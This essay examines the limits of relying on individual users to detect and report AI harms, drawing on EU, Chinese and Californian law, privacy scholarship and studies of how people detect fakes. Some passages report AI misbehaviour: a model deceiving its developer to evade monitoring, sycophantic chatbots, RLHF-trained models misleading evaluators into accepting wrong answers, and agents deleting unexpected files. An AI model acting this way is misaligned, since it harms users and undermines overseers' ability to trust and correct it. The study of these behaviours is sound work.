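# Limits of relying on individual users to detect and report AI harms

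## What AI safety rules ask of users, and the alternatives

Regulators and AI companies rely partly on the public to guard against AI harms. Companies ask new customers to accept terms of use, chatbots carry labels stating that they are AI systems, and anyone who has a bad experience can report it through a button, form or hotline. Privacy law has worked in much the same way for decades, through privacy policies and cookie banners that leave the decision to the visitor. Under this approach, which privacy scholars call self-management, individuals receive notices, choices and rights and must use them to protect themselves.

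Many of the people expected to detect and report AI harms never chose to use an AI system. An affected person is anyone an AI system harms or may harm, whether or not they use it. Examples include a tenant whom a landlord's screening software ranks last and a woman whose face appears in a fake video. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the AI model or system. The deployer, such as an employer or a hospital, puts it to use. A user report is any message from a user or affected person saying that something went wrong, from a single click to a formal complaint.

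Self-management relies on individuals to consent to a risk, notice a harm and report it. Each task requires different knowledge. Someone may accept the terms of use but never notice a fault in the product, or notice a fault but not know whom to tell.

### Consenting and noticing

Users mostly consent by contract. A person who opens an account with a chatbot company clicks to accept its terms. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public there to sign a service agreement with every user who registers, setting out the rights and obligations of both sides (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, translated in AGORA). AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, may also require consent for individual actions. Before an agent deletes files or sends a payment, the product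 may show a prompt that the user approves or refuses. Whoever approves accepts the risk of that action and is often also the last person able to stop it. The tenant is not asked to consent at any point.

The main legal aid to help users notice AI harms is the notice that AI is in use. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes an exception for cases where this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Deployers must also disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, with exceptions for some police uses. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction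 or exposure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that summer gave developers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content but did not postpone the chatbot notice, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that several American states have passed their own chatbot disclosure laws.

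People can learn from this kind of notice that AI is present, but they must judge for themselves whether its output is wrong or harmful. A chatbot's mistaken advice on a medicine carries the same label as its sound advice. Yet the complaint rules depend on somebody having found the fault. Article 18 of the Chinese measures gives a right to complain to users who "discover" that a service breaks the law, and the equivalent EU right belongs to people who already have "grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act.

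### Complaint channels in the EU, China and California

The simplest way to report a problem is the thumbs-down button that chatbot companies commonly place beneath an answer, which sends feedback to the company with one click. Many companies also have a support address or an abuse form. Reporting to a public authority requires more of the user.

In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises AI systems on the market. The complainant need not have been harmed, but the complaint must concern a breach of the Act, so someone harmed by a fully compliant system has nothing to report under this article. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, and the right to complain exists alongside any remedy in court, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's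 *Remedies and penalties*. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement.

Users complain to different authorities depending on the AI system. The AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor, handles systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the rest, along with some exceptions to the AI Office's share, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint about a chatbot from a company that trains its own model would therefore normally go to the AI Office, while one about a hospital's triage tool would more likely go to a national authority.

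The European Commission's web form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, requires the country where the incident occurred, a detailed description of the alleged infringement, and the complainant's identity and contact details. It excludes breaches of other laws and of the Act's Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents. Complaints about those articles go through a separate channel, open to businesses that build products on someone else's model. A third route accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the companies concerned.

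China puts the duty on companies as well as on the state. Under Article 15 of the measures in AGORA, companies must set up easy-to-use complaint portals, publish their complaint process and response times, handle complaints promptly and tell complainants the outcome. Users may also complain directly to the authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and lists the user channels as part of China's.

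In June 2026 China's cyberspace regulator added its own reporting channel for 14 types of violation. These include poorly labelled AI content, deepfakes that impersonate people and unsafe training data for large language models, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026). Members of the public may well encounter the first two, but few people outside a developer ever see training data. In its notice, which GMTEight reposted, the regulator gives a hotline and a website and says it hopes the public will "actively play a role in social supervision".

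California's reporting channel is for much rarer events. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to developers of the most capable models. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, runs a portal where these developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" (*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four events that qualify:

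- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

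Outsiders might see the injuries, but they could seldom tell that stolen weights or a loss of control had caused them, and the fourth event happens largely out of public view. Yet a report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. The law does not cover more ordinary harms. CalMatters (2025) reported critics' objections that it leaves out disinformation, entrenched discrimination and the systems governments use to score people and deny them services.

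Narrower American laws also rely on the individual to act, including New York City's law on automated hiring tools and the federal Take It Down Act on intimate images.

Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for safety learning from those meant to hold someone accountable. They note that few systems manage both, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. A thumbs-down gives a company data to learn from, while an Article 85 complaint is an accusation, which may be why the complaint form requires so much more information.

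### How a harm becomes a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between a harm and its entry in a public database of AI incidents, and a case can drop out at any of them. With small changes, the same stages apply to a complaint to a company or a regulator. One of the paper's examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes.

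1. Somebody notices the harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask only that it be detectable, but for a user report a person must actually detect it. A refused applicant sees the refusal. The unfairness shows only when someone compares applicants across postcodes.
2. Somebody attributes the harm to AI. The applicant may blame their own credit history, or a bank clerk.
3. Somebody documents it, and the document survives. This could be a refusal letter, a screenshot or a saved conversation.
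4. Somebody with access to that evidence reports it, whether to the bank, an authority or a journalist.
5. The body that keeps the record receives the report. A complaint that stays in the bank's customer service department never gets this far.
6. That body accepts the case as in scope.

In Mengesha and colleagues' version, no applicant can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist covers it. The bank eventually replaces the system, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

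Losses at successive stages multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system harms 10,000 people, 40% of them notice, half of those blame the AI, 5% of those report it, and half of the reports reach the right body. That body would receive 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 50 reports. If only 2% of the victims noticed the harm and the other figures stayed the same, it would receive two or three.

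| Step (illustrative figures) | Harm that 40% notice | Harm that 2% notice |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Notice the harm | 4,000 | 200 |
| Blame the AI (half) | 2,000 | 100 |
| Report it (5%) | 100 | 5 |
| Report reaches the right body (half) | 50 | 2 or 3 |

The record contains twenty times as many reports of one harm as of the other, although the two are equally common. Conversely, if an authority received 50 reports of each, the easily noticed harm would have affected 10,000 people and the other 200,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that no reports are lost because people lack documents or their cases are out of scope. In practice, such losses would reduce both report totals further.

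Making it easier to complain has a limited effect. If a better form doubled the share of people who report, the totals would rise to 100 for the first harm and 5 for the second, still a twentyfold gap. Even if everyone who noticed the second harm and blamed the AI sent a report, and every report arrived, the authority would hear from only 100 of the 10,000 people, because the other 9,900 either didn't notice the harm or didn't blame the AI for it.

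Under-reporting is the gap between the harms that occur and those that people report. Even where this gap is stable, report counts are hard to interpret if exposure is also unknown. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur; it can be a number of people, conversations or automated decisions. If use of a chatbot triples while reports about it double, and people's reporting habits have not changed, the harm per use has fallen by a third, but a regulator who sees only the reports would conclude that the product was getting worse.

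The last of the six stages depends on how an incident is defined. An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. Some definitions add near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user, who happens to be a nurse, ignores it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts "near harm" events and could accept the case. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if harm followed, so it would class this one as a hazard at most. Sidhu and colleagues point out that "serious incident", the EU's term for what companies must report, also covers only harm that has happened. California's fourth category, however, can apply before anyone is harmed.

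### The systemic alternatives

Four other arrangements move some or all of the noticing away from the affected person.

In monitoring, a system's developer or deployer continuously collects and analyzes data from the system while it is in use. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers arrange monitoring in layers. Automated filters screen requests and answers, slower and more thorough classifiers check what the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that no real-time filter could catch. Software and the employees who check its alerts are responsible for detecting problems. EU law will require monitoring of high-risk systems, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028.

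A mandatory incident report is a notice that the law requires a developer or deployer to send to an authority after a defined event. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A company can report only the incidents its staff learn about, through monitoring or customer complaints.

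An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, such as whether a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates. The auditor is responsible for looking for faults, and can find ones that no individual applicant could have seen. Audits can also be combined with user reports. Wei and Heim cite a proposal for a citizen reporting system whose reports would lead to audits by a regulator.

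An incident database is a public collection of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports and submissions. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database for editors to review, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort incoming news coverage. Journalists and contributors notice the incidents, though journalists often hear about them from affected people who came forward.

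## The privacy-law critique of self-management, applied to AI harms

The case against self-management comes mainly from Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Harvard Law Review, 2013), he argued that privacy law expected individuals to do work they could not do. The law gave people rights to notice, access and consent, then treated almost any use of their data as legitimate once they had agreed. Solove accepted the rights themselves but objected that lawmakers kept responding to the failure of self-management by prescribing more of it.

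Privacy self-management dates from 1973, when a report for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed principles for computerised records. People should know which record systems exist and be able to correct their own entries, nobody should use data for a new purpose without consent, and record-keepers should prevent misuse. Privacy laws in many countries drew on these principles. Solove points out that nearly every version leaves open which data an organisation may collect and what it may do with them. The individual's consent settles both questions, so the protection depends on the quality of that consent.

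Solove divides the problems with self-management into cognitive problems, which concern how people make decisions, and structural problems, which would remain even if everyone were rational and fully informed. He was writing about personal data, years before the first mass-market chatbots, so applying his argument to AI harms is an extrapolation. Whether each problem also applies to AI harms needs to be checked separately.

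### What people know and how they decide

Few people read privacy notices. Solove cites one survey in which 20% of people said they read them most of the time, and another in which 4.5% said they always did. People may read them even less often than they say. In a study of what people opened online, they went to the page with the contract terms less than 1% of the time. When American banks had to let customers opt out of data sharing, one study found that 0.5% did so. Many people also misunderstand what privacy policies do. In a 2005 survey of American shoppers, 75% thought that a website with a privacy policy could not pass their information to other companies.

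Solove doubts that better writing can fix privacy notices, because a notice short enough to read leaves out the consequences and one that explains them properly is too long. AI labels have the same problem. A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes takes two seconds to read but does not help users identify them. Documentation that gave error rates by subject and language would run to many pages, and few users would open it.

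A rejected job applicant has a harder problem than someone who skips a privacy notice, because she could read every document available to her and still not know whether the screening was faulty. Suppose an employer's screening software marks down gaps in a CV, and mothers lose more interviews as a result than other candidates do. The applicant knows her own CV and result, but to detect the fault she would need the other candidates' CVs and scores. The employer can't simply hand those over, partly because privacy law protects those candidates too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to her own data. But Solove wrote a decade later in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* that understanding how such an algorithm decides requires examining the data of everyone fed into it.

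People also decide badly with the information they do have. They tell researchers that privacy matters to them but give up data for small benefits, and how a company presents a choice affects what they choose. Solove cites an experiment by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, who found that people take more risks, and judge those risks less severe, when they feel in control. Solove adds that the control need not be real. A page of privacy settings may therefore lead people to disclose more than they would without it.

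The privacy literature mostly describes companies exploiting biases that customers already have. A chatbot can also change what a user believes about the subject of the conversation. For example, a man might spend months discussing a business idea with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. By the time he puts his savings into the business, he thinks that his sceptical friends have not understood it and that the chatbot has been his most honest adviser. The complaint system relies on him to report the chatbot's sycophancy, but the sycophancy has damaged the judgement he needs to detect it, and he is more likely to click thumbs-up.

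Laws against manipulation may not help users of a sycophantic model. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a survey of definitions of manipulation, most of which require intent. A model can become sycophantic because users rated agreeable answers highly during training, without anyone at the company wanting that result.

### Problems that careful people would still have

Even someone who read every privacy notice, understood it and weighed it without bias could not keep up with the number of organisations. Solove compares their position to that of a student with five or six teachers, each of whom sets a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. He relies on a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading the privacy policy of every website they visited would take each American more than 200 hours a year, and that the lost time would be worth about $781 billion in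 total. People don't read the policies, and the estimate suggests that this is a sensible decision rather than laziness.

AI agents could recreate this burden within a single product. As a hypothetical example, if an agent asked for permission 50 times a day and each request took 30 seconds to check, the user would spend 25 minutes a day on checking, or 100 hours over 240 working days. Someone supervising ten such agents would need 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. Most people would start approving requests without reading them long before that. Solove describes the same effect, "consent fatigue", in people who face consent requests from thousands of organisations.

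People who never chose the system have difficulty even counting the organisations involved. Someone who applies for 80 jobs may be screened by software from a handful of vendors and find none of them named in the rejection emails. Solove's remark that people cannot manage their privacy with companies they have never heard of applies to such applicants.

#### Harm that appears only in aggregate

Solove's next problem is that individually harmless facts can reveal a damaging one when combined. He imagines a person who discloses 50,000 pieces of data over ten years without being harmed. The 50,001st is equally innocuous, but a new algorithm combines it with some of the earlier ones and infers a damaging fact that the person never disclosed. The person could not have recognised any of these disclosures as dangerous when making it.

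With AI, harm often becomes visible only by aggregating across people. Imagine that a screening model rejects 50% of men and 55% of equally qualified women. Out of 1,000 women it rejects 550, about 50 more than it would have at the men's rate. None of the 550 can tell whether she is one of the 50. An investigator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, would need roughly this many applicants of each sex:

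n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The employer or the software vendor may well hold 3,120 records, while each woman has only her own. The same problem arises with a chatbot that suggests slightly lower salary demands to women, or gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in dialect. Each answer may look reasonable, and the harm exists only as a difference in averages between groups.

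#### Later uses, and later harms

Under privacy law, people mostly have to make decisions about their data when a company collects it, which is too early to judge the risks. The benefits are immediate, but the risks depend on uses that nobody has yet invented, and even experts cannot say what future algorithms will infer. Companies may also change the terms later. In *Murky Consent*, Solove reports an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to do so unilaterally.

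An AI company can also change its product. Someone who accepted a chatbot's terms in March may be using a different model with different faults by November, under the same account. Harm can also surface long after use. For example, a coding agent might write a small firm's booking system, and attackers might exploit a flaw in it a year later. By then the owner may not know which model wrote the code, may no longer have the session, and may blame the hosting company. In that case the owner has completed the first reporting stage, noticing the harm, but can no longer attribute it or document it.

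#### Costs that fall on other people

People deciding whether to share their data have little reason to consider the effects on others. Someone who uploads their contacts to a social network exposes those people's details, and someone who takes a genetic test reveals part of their relatives' genomes. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove illustrates a subtler connection with the board game Clue, in which players identify a murderer by eliminating the other suspects. If Colonel Mustard is guilty and has his record deleted, players can still identify him because the remaining records clear everyone else. Machine learning works on the same principle, since a model's inferences about one person depend on patterns in many other people's data.

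A person harmed by an AI system may never have used it. A woman whose face appears in a fake video never accepted the system's terms, has no response to rate, and has no log of the conversation that produced the video. The user who requested the video got what they wanted, so they have little reason to report it. The woman in the video can complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, but she may be unable to identify the system that infringed the Act.

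Some harms have no individual victim. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes three kinds of AI harm. Individual harm damages one person's interests, and collective harm damages those of a group's members. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law, and Smuha argues that it is more than the sum of the harms to individuals. If a chatbot with 100 million users describes one party's policies a little more warmly than another's, each answer looks fair and no user has a personal loss to report. Even a user who suspected the bias might have too small a personal stake for a court to hear the case. Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies, because it gives members of the public rights to information and access to courts without proof of personal injury, and has public bodies do much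 of the measuring, so that detecting pollution depends less on residents.

### From individual rights to duties on companies

Solove's later work puts even less responsibility on the individual. *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* compares relying on privacy rights to "arming an individual with a dagger to fight an entire army". Each right creates a chore that a person must repeat for every organisation and again as the data change. For each right, Solove proposes a duty that would achieve the same aim without anyone having to invoke it. For example, alongside a right to correct errors in one's record, the law can require organisations to keep accurate records. The AI equivalent of the right to correction would be a button for reporting wrong answers, and the equivalent of the duty would be a requirement to test the model before release and fix any problems found.

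Solove also describes how complaints shape enforcement. Regulators learn of many violations from individuals, who readily notice when a company ignores their request but have little chance of seeing other violations, which he writes "occur in the shadows". California's attorney general published examples of early enforcement under the state's privacy law, and most concerned faulty privacy notices, missing opt-out links and unanswered requests. The law's content could also explain this pattern, since rights and notices make up most of the law and would dominate its enforcement anyway. But if he is right about complaints, an AI regulator that depended on them would hear a lot about missing chatbot labels and very little about skewed scoring.

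In *Murky Consent*, Solove draws on the philosopher Heidi Hurd's idea that consent works "moral magic", as when it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". He argues that most privacy consent is too poorly informed or too pressured to have that effect, yet the law treats it as either present or absent. He proposes that the law recognise an intermediate kind, murky consent, which would give a company a weak and revocable licence subject to four duties. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risk.

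Today, a user who approves an AI agent's request to "clean up old files" without looking closely may appear to have accepted the loss of whatever the agent deletes. Under Solove's duties, the approval would still let the agent proceed, but the company would have to make clear beforehand what the agent was about to delete. The company would also remain responsible if the agent wiped a folder that no reasonable user would have expected it to touch, or if a recoverable deletion would have served as well. Solove limits his argument to privacy because consent works differently in different fields, so applying it to agents needs a separate defence. The best defence is probably that in both fields users face standard terms and frequent prompts, and know far less than the company.

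*Kafka in the Age of AI* (Solove and Hartzog, 2024) calls the two approaches the Individual Control Model and the Societal Structure Model. The Individual Control Model is meant to empower people to manage their own data. Solove and Hartzog trace it to Alan Westin, who in 1967 defined privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves when and how others learn about them. The Societal Structure Model restricts what organisations may do, whatever individuals have agreed to, and addresses harm to society as well as to the person. Most privacy laws follow the Individual Control Model. The GDPR combines the two, but Solove and Hartzog think its structural parts, such as impact assessments, are vague enough for companies to treat as paperwork.

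They argue that AI makes the weakness of individual control obvious. If a system judges a person from data about millions of others, giving that person control over their own data is "plainly inapposite". They welcome the AI Act as a turn towards the structural model because it bans some uses outright and regulates others by risk, without relying mainly on individuals to act.

That praise came while the EU was still completing the Act, and delays since then have made the praise less deserved. The bans took effect in 2025 and the chatbot notice already applies, but the EU has postponed high-risk duties that include most of the rules meant to protect the rejected applicant. The Act also leaves much of the detail of its high-risk requirements to standards bodies, and it gives harmed people no right to sue a company for breaking it. A structural law can still be weak if nobody with the necessary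 expertise and independence enforces it.

Solove and Hartzog also go beyond the 2013 argument by contending that people would give their control away even if they could exercise it, as Kafka's characters submit to authorities that have not forced them. The novels illustrate this vividly but cannot show how common it is. The psychological studies they cite alongside the novels, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, involve situations rather different from choosing app settings. The case for duties on companies doesn't need this claim, because it is enough that the applicant cannot see the other scores.

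### Why harmed people stay silent, and who gets the blame

The privacy-law critique explains why people consent badly, but the classic account of why they fail to complain comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, describes three steps between an injury and a dispute. Naming is recognising an experience as injurious. Blaming is holding somebody else at fault for it, which turns the injury into a grievance. Claiming is taking the grievance to the party believed responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins if that party refuses.

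Felstiner, Abel and Sarat suspected that naming mattered most, although it is the hardest step to study. In their example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped regarding this as normal. Before then, counting claims would have made the work look safe.

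Naming and claiming correspond roughly to the noticing and reporting stages for AI harms. Blaming requires more than attributing the harm to AI. The man who lost his savings may realise the chatbot encouraged him and still think the decision was his own. A tenant may know that software ranked her last and assume the ranking was correct. Both have connected the outcome to an AI system, but neither has a grievance, because neither thinks anyone did wrong. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat observed that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious, and less likely to complain about it if they do.

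Self-blame seems to be common when technology is involved. Solove and Hartzog cite a study by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen in which people often blamed themselves after a company used their data in ways they had neither expected nor wanted. The warnings on AI products may encourage the same reaction. A chatbot company's advice to check important information is sensible, but it also gives users who did not check a reason to blame themselves for a loss.

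Solove and Hartzog describe how companies offered people privacy choices, people did not use them, and some commentators concluded that people cared little about privacy. In data security, organisations expect customers to memorise hundreds of strong passwords and spot forged emails, then scold those who fail. Companies and regulators may similarly assume that an AI product with few complaints is harmless. This mistake is easy to make because they see the complaints but have no comparable count of the people who never recognised their injury.

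Companies have reasons to favour arrangements that leave the decision with the user. IAI's *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control* quotes Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that people want "control over what they share and what they don't". Offering more settings costs a company less than a limit on what it may build, and the company can point to those settings after something goes wrong. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, argues in *Privacy's Rights Trap* that individual rights "normalize the notion that privacy should be an individual responsibility" and crowd out structural reform.

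Reporting channels can crowd out other protections, but this is far from inevitable. The AI Act and China's rules for generative AI both combine complaint channels with duties on companies. Waldman's warning applies more strongly where a reporting channel is the only protection, or where a legislature treats it as a reason to omit others.

### Consent comes before the harm, a report after it

Solove's critique applies only partly to user reporting, because reporting differs from consent. Consent changes in advance what a company may lawfully do to the person who gives it, and a bad decision leaves that person exposed. A user report only supplies information about something that has already happened, and it mostly benefits other people.

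The problem of scale is therefore much less serious for detection than for consent, because a low rate of participation can be enough to detect a harm. If only one person in a thousand reads a privacy policy, that reading does not protect the other 999. But if 10,000 people suffer the same AI harm and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that the company receives at least one report is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. One report may be enough for an engineer to reproduce a fault and correct it for everyone, although statistical faults take many more.

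User reporting works only if some of those affected can notice the harm, and it works poorly for rare harms. If each of 20 victims has the same one in a thousand chance of reporting, the probability of even one report is about 2%. User reporting therefore works best for frequent, conspicuous faults and worst for subtle or uncommon ones, however severe.

Reporters also need less foresight than people who consent, because the event has already happened. They do not have to predict what a company will do with their data in ten years, but they do have to work out what caused the event. This is easy when a chatbot gives a plainly dangerous instruction, but for the hacked booking system it may be as hard as prediction would have been. Aggregation is no easier after the event, and the applicant still cannot tell that a model is unfair once it has rejected her.

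Relying on individuals works less well for reporting than for consent, because they have less to gain from reporting. People usually get something at once when they consent, so companies obtain plenty of consent. Reporting takes time and sometimes means giving up anonymity, and the benefit goes mainly to strangers. A tenant who proves that the ranking software is faulty may improve the next tenant's chances, but the flat has already gone to somebody else. Economists would expect too few people to report, even among those who recognise the harm and know where to complain, a prediction that surveys of harmed people can test.

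Silence also has different legal meanings in privacy and in AI harm reporting. Under the American approach to privacy, people who fail to opt out count as having consented, though Solove objects that inaction "signifies nothing". The law doesn't generally treat an unreported AI harm as accepted, so failing to report is less dangerous than failing to opt out. But an official who reads a low complaint count as evidence of safety informally draws much the same inference from silence.

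### The case for keeping individuals involved

Solove called self-management "certainly a necessary component of any regulatory regime", partly because notices and rights affect companies even when customers ignore them. To write privacy notices under a 1999 banking law, many American financial institutions had to find out how data moved between their departments, often for the first time. Companies also hired privacy officers, who influenced the design of products. A complaint channel might affect AI companies in a similar way. To tell complainants the outcome, as China's rules require, someone at the company has to read the complaints and find out what the system did.

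Solove's other reason is paternalism, which creates what he calls the consent dilemma. If people's consent is not meaningful, the obvious remedy is for the law to decide for them, but that takes away even more of their freedom. He imagines a woman with bulimia who wants to write publicly about her illness. An employer may later hold it against her, but writing helps her, may help others, and could start a career. A rule that stopped her in order to protect her privacy would limit her autonomy in the name of protecting it. Some people also like personalised advertising, and the law lets adults take risks such as smoking and working in coal mines.

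AI presents many such choices. An adult may want blunt medical information, violent fiction or a companion chatbot that others find unhealthy, and may judge the benefits better than a regulator can. Solove's proposals try to preserve such choices. They include default rules that people can bargain away, outright bans only in extreme cases, and controls when data is put to a new use instead of when it is collected. He compares the result to buying milk or a car, where customers choose among products and trust that all of them meet basic safety standards.

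The charge of paternalism is weak, though, against most measures for detecting AI harm. A bank that tests its credit model for bias does not override any applicant's decision, because no applicant chose to be scored unfairly. The woman in the fake video and the tenant also had no choice that the law could override. The charge is stronger against measures that block what an adult user has asked for. Company monitoring raises a separate objection, because software or staff may read private conversations.

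Some scholars defend control more directly. Michael Birnhack, in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*, accepts that people have little control in practice, especially over data-driven companies, but still defends the ideal. *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control* distinguishes the failure of notices and the impossibility of managing one's data alone from the claim that control should stop being a central value of privacy law. It accepts that consent-based systems are flawed but argues that people need a sense of control to be autonomous and to form an identity. The experiment by Brandimarte and her colleagues complicates this defence, because a feeling of control can lead people to take greater risks. That is a reason to make the control real, so that a user who switches off a chatbot's memory, for instance, can rely on the company to stop storing the conversations.

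Susser (2019) argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that notices can be useful even to people who cannot give meaningful consent. For example, a rejection letter disclosing that software ranked the applications gives the applicant no real choice, but it allows her to attribute the outcome to AI and lets journalists and regulators identify which employers to question. Solove also counts accountability to experts and regulators among the purposes of a right to information.

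In *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*, Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that privacy rights are necessary but insufficient by themselves. She argues that they protect dignity and autonomy and are also part of how a law is governed. On that view, the number of people who use a right is a poor measure of its worth. A person outside the regulator who can bring a case may expose a problem that the regulator has missed or would rather not pursue.

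A single complaint can change the rules for everybody. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority that a Google search for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of his property over debts. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled in his case that people can demand that search engines leave out certain results about them. His case is a better precedent for complaints about AI than the ordinary use of a privacy right, which, as Solove notes, often affects only the person who exercises it. Unlike the rejected applicant, though, Costeja González could find the evidence by searching for his own name.

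## Experiments on whether people notice AI harm

Solove's critique predicts that people will miss many AI harms. Experimenters can test part of this prediction by planting a fault and counting how many participants find it. These studies examine noticing, the first stage of reporting, which can fail in several ways. Some participants never see the error. Others recognize that a system is biased but misjudge its effect on their own opinions. Many also rate a harmful answer above a better one, so they see no reason to complain.

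### Missing the error

The largest body of evidence concerns fake images, voices and videos. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. According to a summary by Ceartas, a commercial vendor, the 86,155 participants were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on audio (62%) and worst on images (53%).

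These averages combine crude fakes with very good ones. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment by Korshunov and Marcel in which viewers caught 71% of lower-quality fake videos but only 24% of high-quality ones, which is far worse than guessing. Viewers do this badly because they assume that what they see is real. They accept 60% to 75% of genuine videos and about the same share of the best fakes.

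*Is this real?* (2026) found the same bias with still pictures of faces. Participants scored near chance and had little confidence in their judgements of the fakes, while a neural network sorted the same pictures with excellent accuracy. Cognitive traits, emotional traits and internet skills did not explain who did better, so it would be hard to identify a group of users whose reports deserve more trust.

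Better technology also makes fakes harder to detect. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 2,215 participants, on whether people could tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. Fakes voiced by the best text-to-speech software of the time were harder to spot than the same fakes voiced by actors. Changing the share of speeches that were fake did not significantly affect detection.

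Viewers who are poor at telling fake videos from real ones also raise false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 videos include 10 high-quality fakes, and that viewers catch 24% of the fakes but wrongly suspect 30% of the real videos. They would flag two or three fakes and 297 real videos. Outside a laboratory, nobody asks viewers to judge every video, so they would flag far fewer of both kinds, but reviewers would still have to find a few correct reports among many mistaken ones.

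Wrong answers in text are easy to miss too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the second. They suspected this training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

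Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge a small model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for one of them. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, which they could run and test. Participants earned more money for correct judgements. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general ratings of chatbots. For the programming task, they used two easy tests as a substitute for human approval.

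| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's arguments led evaluators to accept more than half of the wrong reading answers, which is worse than guessing. Time pressure probably contributed. Evaluators had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The programmers, who had ten minutes, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but some faulty programs passed every test they wrote.

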